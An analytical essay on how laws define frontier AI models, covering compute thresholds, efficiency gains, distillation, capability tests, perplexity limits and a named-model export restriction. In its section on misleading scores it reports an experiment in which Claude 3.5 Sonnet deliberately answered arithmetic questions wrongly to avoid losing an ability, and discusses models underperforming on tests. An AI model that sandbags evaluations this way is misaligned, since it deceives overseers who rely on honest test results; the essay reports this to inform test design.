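Epoch AI first estimated the compute of the largest training run in each future year by multiplying a developer's projected spending on chips by the operations per second that a dollar buys and by the length of the run. If past trends continue, this figure grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. Epoch AI then assumed that compute would be distributed across the year's other models as it had been since 2010, with a few models close to the largest run and many using a small fraction of its compute. Finally, it projected how many notable models developers would publish, drew that many at random from this distribution,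 and counted those above the compute threshold.

The count climbs quickly because the largest run pulls away from the threshold. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model known to exceed 10^26, with about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. At 4.6 times a year, the largest run would reach

3.5 × 10^26 × 4.6² ≈ 7.4 × 10^27 FLOP

by February 2027, and a model would then need little more than 1% of that to cross the line. By 2030, a run of 10^26 would be about average for a notable model.

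The median projection for 2030 is 235 models. The projection falls to 61 if investment stalls and only one or two companies keep up, and rises to 528 if AI proves very profitable. Even the median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts of power for training in 2030, roughly the summer generating capacity of Pennsylvania. Epoch AI had already lowered its spending assumption because an earlier version needed an implausible amount of power.

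The projection counts all versions built on one training run as a single model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, therefore count as one. A law that counts each version separately would cover more models. The number of regulated companies should grow more slowly than the number of covered models, since one developer may own a dozen.

Actual counts are out of date. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP runs only to mid-2025. It has 33 entries, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 foundation models above that line by the end of 2028. For 10^26, a 2026 table from Epoch AI has estimates above the line for Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but no compute figure for later leading models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without those figures,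 nobody outside the companies can tell whether the projection of 30 by the start of 2027 is on course. Published estimates can also change enough to move a model across the line. Epoch AI once put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American line, and now puts it at 3.8 × 10^26, well above it.

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 critique from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that legislators meant to cover a handful of systems and will end up covering a couple of hundred. But covering that many is over-inclusive only if many of them are harmless. A developer that uses 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably get a more capable model than xAI got with Grok 3 in 2025. If Grok 3 was dangerous enough to regulate, the later model probably is too. The objection is stronger if the law's purpose is to watch whoever is in the lead.

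### How fast the needed compute falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their results on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score S depends on its training compute F as follows:

S = k × ln F + b,

where k is the gain from extra compute and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods and data. From three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, they estimated k at 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

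e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

This figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. One Llama family implied a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20. When Ho and colleagues instead looked for successive models that reached the same score with less compute, they found factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

Other estimates vary almost as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits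 on AI development.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the high figure, 60, depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That is a fair criticism of 60 as a measure of scientific progress. It matters less to a legislator, because a compute threshold covers inefficient models too, and the legal question is how soon somebody can match one of them using less compute than the threshold.

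Some of the gain may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. If so, developers working far below a threshold gain less than the averages suggest. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions are about runs 100,000 times larger.

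### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a covered model used F operations when the law passed, the threshold is T, and the needed compute falls by a factor of g each year. A model below the line can match it after

t = ln(F ÷ T) ÷ ln g years.

For Grok 3, F ÷ T is 3.5 under the American threshold and 35 under the European one.

| Yearly fall in needed compute | Years until a model below 10^26 can match Grok 3 | Years until a model below 10^25 can match it |
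|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| 3 times | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 6 times | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 60 times | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A threshold ten times lower adds about 1.3 years of coverage if the needed compute falls by a factor of 6 a year. But the formula assumes that the covered model was as efficient as any of its day, and real models often aren't. The next table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores on its Capabilities Index, which applies Ho and colleagues' method on a different scale. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart on the index.

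| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 122.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.9 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

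DeepSeek-R1 came out a month before Grok 3 and scored about the same with 1% of the compute. So from the day Grok 3 was released, the American threshold covered it but not a model of similar general ability. By the time California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, GPT-5 had matched Grok 4 while staying below the American threshold. Four months later, Kimi K2.5 also matched Grok 4, and it was below the European threshold too.

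These comparisons are rough, and benchmark scores do not measure how dangerous a model is. The uncertainty ranges for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 overlap, so the three are best treated as level. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The institute also changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, so newer scores may differ.

The contrast between GPT-4.5 and Kimi K2.5 is harder to dismiss. GPT-4.5 used about 65 times as much compute but scored ten points lower, and their ranges do not overlap. A threshold low enough to cover Kimi K2.5 would also cover Llama 3-70B, which scored 15 points lower than GPT-4.5. No compute threshold could therefore cover Kimi K2.5 and leave out the two weaker models.

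Revising the threshold is also hard, because the two kinds of drift call for opposite corrections. Epoch AI's projection suggests raising the threshold or hiring more regulators. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that the threshold must fall as dangerous models need less compute to train. A legislature that started at 10^26 and multiplied the threshold by 4.6 each year to keep up with the largest runs would reach 4.5 × 10^28 after four years. One that divided it by 6 each year to keep covering the same abilities would reach 7.7 × 10^22, below even the European Commission's lower threshold of 10^23. Even with an annual review, drafters have to decide whether they are regulating the most advanced models or every model that can do a certain kind of harm.

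### Models made from other models

Part of the fall in the compute needed to train capable models comes from how compute is counted. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of BERT, its teacher, and took 3% as much compute to train. Epoch AI points out that the usual figures count only the compute used to train the student, not the teacher.

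A small model can learn only so much through distillation from a larger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, which scored about 80% on problems from a mathematics competition, with smaller models distilled from it. One with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. The article tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold if the smaller model must keep a broad range of abilities, and by much more if it needs only a narrow range. The narrow case is more worrying for a law about a particular danger, such as help with making weapons.

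*Beyond FLOPs*, an article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in Harvard's JOLT Digest, explains that New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the March 2026 amendments replaced the cost condition and the distillation clause with California's wording. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so the distillation clause will never have applied to anyone, though a bill in Arizona copied it.

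Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. If Moonshot did so for Kimi K2.5, and the Claude model was above the threshold, the clause in New York's original definition might have covered Kimi K2.5 despite its small training run. Prosecutors would have had to prove where the training data came from, which is much harder than counting parameters. And like the clause on copies in the American gun ban, the clause would not have covered an equally capable model that a developer had trained independently.

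The European Commission's guidelines take another route and add the teacher's compute to the student's. Suppose a teacher has 100 billion active parameters and took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a student takes 5 × 10^24 and learns from 100 billion tokens of the teacher's output. Writing those tokens takes about

2 × 100 billion × 100 billion = 2 × 10^22 FLOP,

so a rule that counts only the production of the data raises the student's total by less than half a percent. Adding the teacher's whole training run raises it to 2.05 × 10^26, above every threshold. But it would do the same for a student small enough to run on a phone. It also assumes that the student's developer can find out how much compute went into the teacher, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish. A drafter could limit the damage by setting a minimum size for the student, and by counting only teachers whose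 outputs the developer chose to train on, since ordinary web pages now contain a great deal of text written by AI.

### Computation at the time of use

A developer can also improve a model's answers without training it further. A model that reasons at length, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can solve problems that it fails to solve when it answers immediately. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that software that gives a model tools and a lasting memory has a similar effect. He suggests that an ability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute to answer. These figures are only illustrative, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on most of its measures at about the time developers turned to reasoning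 models, though they also increased reinforcement learning in the same months.

The thresholds that Ansari compared, in the EU AI Act and the revoked American executive order, don't count this computation. Adding it to the total would make the problem worse. A chatbot with 37 billion active parameters that wrote 10 trillion tokens a day would perform about 7.4 × 10^23 operations daily. It would pass 10^26 in four and a half months without becoming any more capable, even if its answers were harmless.

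The amount of computation used on one task is what matters, and it depends on the user's budget as well as on the model. A developer can see and limit such use when the model runs on its own servers, but not once it has released the parameters. The best a drafter can do under a compute threshold is require every safety test to give the model as much computation as a well-funded user could buy.

### Has anyone stayed below a line on purpose?

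Brookings reports a worry that California's law creates a "regulatory cliff" that would tempt companies to keep a model's training compute just under 10^26 FLOP or their revenue just under $500 million. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn raise the possibility that developers would stop training at the threshold and, as a result, release models that are more error-prone and harmful. These are predictions, and neither article names a company that has done any of these things.

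OpenAI probably didn't limit GPT-5's training compute to avoid regulation. The model used perhaps a sixth of the compute of GPT-4.5, which put it below the American threshold, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, after President Trump had revoked the executive order and before any state had enacted a law with that threshold. It was also more than six times over the European threshold. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a commercial explanation. OpenAI had found that it could get better results by putting more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model, and competition left it no time to do the same with a larger one. The Chinese models below 10^25 can be explained by their developers having far fewer chips.

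Public data could not reveal the kind of bunching that economists found among cars and banks. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and in its tests these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is too imprecise to distinguish 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25. Six models on its list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so their developers could have stayed below the European threshold by using slightly less training compute. They had little reason to, because the European duties did not begin until August 2025, after the list ends.

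Developers may have little incentive to stay below the threshold while the legal duties are light. A company that spends $140 million on a training run is unlikely to weaken its product to avoid publishing a safety framework. The incentive would be stronger if the law required a licence or forbade release. Efficient methods also let a developer stay below the threshold without giving up much capability, and an outsider could not tell whether it had chosen them to save money or to avoid the law. Proof of its motive would have to come from internal plans or an employee.

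### Definition or first filter

Ansari reports that Hooker called compute thresholds shortsighted in 2024, before any model was known to have crossed 10^26. Hooker argued that they assume a stable relationship between training compute and risk, and ignore what happens after training. The scores of GPT-4.5 and Kimi K2.5 support the view that the relationship is unstable, at least for capability.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that thresholds may push developers towards designs that need less compute, for reasons unrelated to safety. But they think a law needs a clear line, because a test with several qualitative parts would leave companies too uncertain. The Center for Data Innovation wants a federal agency to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

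In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, and Sacks said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A training run of that size costs about $14 million in rented chips. On Epoch AI's assumption that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, it would cost about $5 million in four years, which many start-ups could afford. But most start-ups build on other companies' models and never train one from scratch, and the forecast of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 falls far short of most of Silicon Valley. Sacks would have a better case if the draft also covered companies that only fine-tune a large model.

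Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that compute is a poor measure of risk. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and acknowledged that the law might miss some powerful models. Others whom Ansari cites would use the threshold as a first filter to decide which models to test for capabilities and monitor after release. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model that it misses may never be tested. That favours a low threshold with an easy first duty, such as filing a one-page notice.

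The filter argument fits European law better than American law, because a European provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. In California, New York and Illinois, the compute figure is part of the definition, so Kimi K2.5 would be outside all three laws regardless of what tests showed it could do.

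## Writing a capability threshold

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. They include models that advanced the state of the art, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). His figures cover single training runs, so later rounds of training may push some models' totals above 10^26 FLOP. Unless they do, some of the strongest models in the world are not frontier models under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

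A capability threshold could cover a model regardless of its training compute. The drafter can describe the ability in words, compare the model with the most capable models of its time, or set a score on a test.

### Describing the ability

Executive Order 14110, which introduced the 10^26 figure, also had a general definition based on capability. It covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the order's three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. The order introduced these examples with "such as", so officials could have applied the definition to models that posed an unlisted danger.

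The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous ability. That was sensible, because users can often get round safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them with further training. The phrase "easily modified" also covered models that were not yet dangerous but could be made so with little effort. But the order did not define "easily". Almost anyone could afford a $500 modification, while a $5 million one would be easy for a government but too expensive for most criminals. A drafter could settle this by setting a cost limit, such as counting any modification costing less than $100,000 as easy.

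The order also required a model to have at least tens of billions of parameters, which brought back one of the weaknesses of a technical threshold. A 5-billion-parameter model distilled from a larger one for a single dangerous task would have fallen outside the definition, however well it performed.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies more on described abilities. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. Such a list is hard to avoid, because a ban that took effect only after somebody had built a superintelligence would come too late. But the earlier a trait appears in AI development, the more existing products will have it. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

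Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would also need a way to measure what it covers. AI models already write much of the code at the companies that train them, so without one, a court would have to decide how much of the work a model can do before it counts as the builder. A loosely worded ban could be void for vagueness, as the gun ordinance in Columbus was.

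### Comparing a model with the best of its day

The EU AI Act uses a relative threshold. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits for a wider group of models, those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

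If B(t) is the best score that any model has achieved by time t, measured in years, the one-year rule covers a model with score s as long as

s ≥ B(t − 1).

When the best score rises, the threshold rises a year later without an amendment to the law. Because the threshold is based on scores, cheaper chips and better training methods do not make it obsolete.

The one-year rule would have covered Kimi K2.5, which is below even the European compute threshold, but only for a few months. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index when Moonshot released it in January 2026, well above the 139.9 of DeepSeek-R1, one of the leading models a year earlier. But GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, so Kimi K2.5 fell more than a year behind in August 2026. If the small gap between those two scores is only measurement error, Kimi K2.5 would have stayed covered until about November, a year after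 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 154 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Either way, the law would have stopped covering Kimi K2.5 within a year of its release, even though anyone who had downloaded it could still do everything with it that they could in January.

A model that can help an amateur make a weapon can still do so after a competitor releases a better one, so a relative threshold is a poor fit for a fixed danger. Under a literal reading of the European wording, models would fall out of coverage even faster, since GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4 came out. Grok 4's training compute would still bring it within the Act's presumption, however. A relative threshold can also cover a harmless model, because some model is always the best.

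How long a model stays covered also depends on whether the law measures its gap from the best model in points or in time. Suppose a law covers every model within 14 points of the best score. A model that leads on its release day stays covered for two years if the best score rises by 7 points a year, but for only one year if it rises by 14. Epoch AI found that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a law that used a fixed point gap would have stopped covering leading models in about half the time. Under a one-year rule, the leading model is covered for at least a year however fast scores rise.

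A drafter could instead fix each model's status permanently on its release day. Kimi K2.5 would then remain subject to the law, but a model with identical abilities released in 2027 would not be. Only a fixed level of ability would treat the two alike. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 tried to set one. It covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024". Legislators later dropped the clause and added the cost condition. The clause would have kept covering models as training became more efficient, but no known model of 2024 had used that much compute, so nobody could have measured the performance it referred to. A better version would name an existing model and require the regulator to keep a working copy for comparison.

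A relative threshold works well when a law's purpose is to watch for the unexpected. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses definitions that cover a model only until regulators understand it, and for that purpose older models should drop out. A law could reasonably use a relative threshold for a duty to test new models before release, but it should not use one for a duty to protect dangerous models from theft, because a dangerous model is still worth stealing after newer models surpass it.

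### Setting a score on a test

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. The threshold is a level of skill, and the order mentions no compute figure.

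A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The scheme is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in this part authorises a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme may leave gaps if major developers stay out or officials draw the criteria too narrowly. The order's subject is already narrow, since a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

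Officials finished the framework by early August, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported that the administration shared details with more than ten companies at a meeting on August 4 and told them that the tests would exclude open-weight models for now. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the exemption as one for cheaper open models. Because of the exemption, even a good benchmark will not lead to early review of open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw after release.

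The secrecy drew complaints. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objected that the White House had previewed the rules for big companies and largely left out open-source developers. More than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked for the framework's release, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government then declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

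In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models the framework covers as an open question, and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That description is fair if companies feel unable to refuse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, told 高 that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk. In June, the government had already used export controls against two Anthropic models.

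The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are plausible ones. A realistic hacking test may contain working attacks on real software, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them, or to fail them. These are good reasons to hide the questions but weaker reasons to hide the required score, and they hardly apply to a framework that the government has not classified. A regulator could publish the types of task, some retired examples and the pass mark, and keep the current questions secret, as examination boards do. Nvidia could design a chip to score just below a published limit because it could calculate the score itself, but a developer that can't see the questions would find it much harder to make a model score just below the pass mark.

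The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a separate objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and cleared staff, assess the models independently and leave the final decision to the agencies. That would fix much of the problem without making the test public.

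### What a developer can know, and when

Before training, it is harder for a developer to tell whether a model will meet a capability threshold than whether it will meet a compute threshold. How much harder depends on the form of the capability threshold.

| Form | Before training | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described ability, as in Executive Order 14110 | A forecast based on earlier and smaller models | Its own test results, with no fixed level to compare them with | Users may find abilities that the tests missed |
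| Comparison with the best models | A forecast of its own score and a guess about competitors | Where the model ranks that day on public benchmarks | The model drops out when competitors have moved far enough ahead |
| Published score on a test | A forecast to compare with a known line | A definite result, if it can take the test | The same result until the model or the test changes |
| Classified score, as in Executive Order 14409 | Whatever officials tell it about a model under development | The NSA's decision, if it asks for one | Unclear, as the order has no procedure for retesting or removal |

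Capability forecasts are useful but rough. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six methods of predicting how well AI agents would do on benchmarks. Some predicted scores directly from compute or release date, and others first estimated general ability. A developer training its largest model yet can safely assume that it will pass a threshold the last model nearly reached, but a developer that expects to finish close to the threshold cannot know whether its model will pass. A duty that applies during training would therefore have to depend on the developer's forecast, much as California's definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute the developer intends to use.

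European legislators conceded in a recital to the AI Act that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. Brundage and colleagues would deal with this by attaching conditions to each audit finding and letting the finding lapse once those conditions no longer held. A statute could likewise let a test result lapse, and require a new test, after any major change to the model or its tools.

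### Why a score can mislead

Developers usually want high benchmark scores because they attract customers. A legal threshold gives them a reason to want low ones, and a model can score below its true ability without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of its attempts. A test that allows one attempt will give it a score of 5%. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked, and who lets the model try 50 times, will succeed with a probability of

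1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%,

if the attempts are independent. The law therefore has to say how many attempts, how much computation and which tools the tester must allow.

A capability threshold should also specify what access the tester gets. A 2024 forum post on the release of Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the British government's testers had received only shallow access to the model. It argued that testers with such access may miss dangerous abilities that users later find with more time and better techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. A tester who cannot do that may measure how often a model refuses rather than what it can do.

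Some models have also held back on tests without being told to. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read documents stating that a high arithmetic score would lead its developers to remove its mathematical ability. It then gave wrong answers to questions it could normally solve. A capability threshold creates a similar situation, since a model may learn from public documents that a high score will restrict its use. Testers can look for signs of this by comparing scores under different instructions, or by briefly training the model on the test tasks to see whether its score jumps.

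Chance adds another error. If a model would succeed on 60% of all possible tasks of some kind, and the test has 200 of them, the standard error of its score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

With a threshold at 60%, that model would pass or fail more or less by luck. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the error but quadruples the cost. At $20 of computing per attempt, giving a model ten attempts at each of 200 tasks costs $40,000. That adds little to the cost of a $140 million training run, but more than a quarter to the cost of a university's $140,000 run. Every developer near the threshold has to pay for the test, including those who turn out to be below it, whereas a compute threshold lets them find out with a short calculation. Tests on people cost far more, because learning whether a model helps amateurs with laboratory work requires volunteers, a control group and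 often months of work.

A benchmark also stops being informative when most models approach full marks, which researchers call saturation. On MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 about 86% in 2023, and later models clustered around 90%. A fixed pass mark on a saturated test still covers the strongest models, but it also covers most of the weaker ones, and there is little room to raise it. Saturation harms a relative threshold more, because nobody can tell from the scores which model is ahead.

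Indexes that combine many benchmarks stay useful longer than single benchmarks because their operators can add harder tests. But if a statute had covered models scoring 150 on Epoch AI's index, the meaning of that threshold could have changed in November 2026, when the institute revised its statistical method. The statute would need to name a version of the index and specify who converts old scores to new ones.

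Even an accurate score may not correspond to any particular harm. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, a scale whose step sizes depend on its designers' assumptions. A rise from 140 to 150 need not mean the same gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160, and a legislator cannot infer from a score of 150 that a model can break into a bank. A test of specific dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a realistic copy of a company's network, is closer to the harm, but the harm also depends on who can use the model and how good the defences are.

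### The proposal to use perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure on November 22, 2026. He proposed that AI developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches some concrete milestone. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also used perplexity as a measure in a broader proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability.

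Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage that was not in its training data and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N,

and perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower numbers are better, so a limit on perplexity is a floor that models may not go below.

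OpenAI published results for 13 models, using text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity has some of the advantages of compute as a legal measure. Developers can forecast it from smaller training runs and measure it before a model is finished. Unlike compute, it also reflects improvements in method, so a perplexity threshold could cover a strong model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

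Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

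OpenAI's own data support this criticism. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. A perplexity threshold set slightly beyond GPT-4's level could have missed nearly all the progress in reasoning that OpenAI made in those years. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already criticised frontier AI laws for being based on the assumption that larger-scale pretraining is the path to more advanced abilities, and a perplexity threshold would repeat that assumption.

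Kaplan's next objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of those a probability of 10^−100, its average loss rises by

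230 ÷ 1,000 = 0.23,

which is more than a year's progress at the recent rate. The model would be just as good at finding software flaws. Nvidia at least had to slow its chips down to meet the export rules.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

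The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Pachocki had proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, and had acknowledged that it doesn't measure advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Measuring the loss per character would fix this, but a regulator would still need a large body of text that no developer had trained on.

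OpenAI proposed perplexity for an agreement among developers, not for a statute. A drafter could still use it as an early trigger. If a partly trained model predicted text better than a set level, its developer would have to give the finished model a full set of capability tests. To deal with the missing letter Z, the law would have to disregard any change a developer made mainly to raise the loss, and an official would then have to prove why the developer made the change.

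## Naming particular models or developers

An official can restrict a model by name without counting operations or waiting for a test result. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models by name, three days after their release. Anthropic withdrew both for all customers worldwide within hours, and the department lifted the controls on June 30.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

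Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong protections against use for hacking. It gave Mythos 5 fewer protections and limited access to selected partners, so they could find software weaknesses before attackers did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.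 Its older models stayed available.

The department had sent the same kind of letter to Nvidia about the H20 chip, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

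Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model exports it, because the user receives answers but not the model's parameters. The department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

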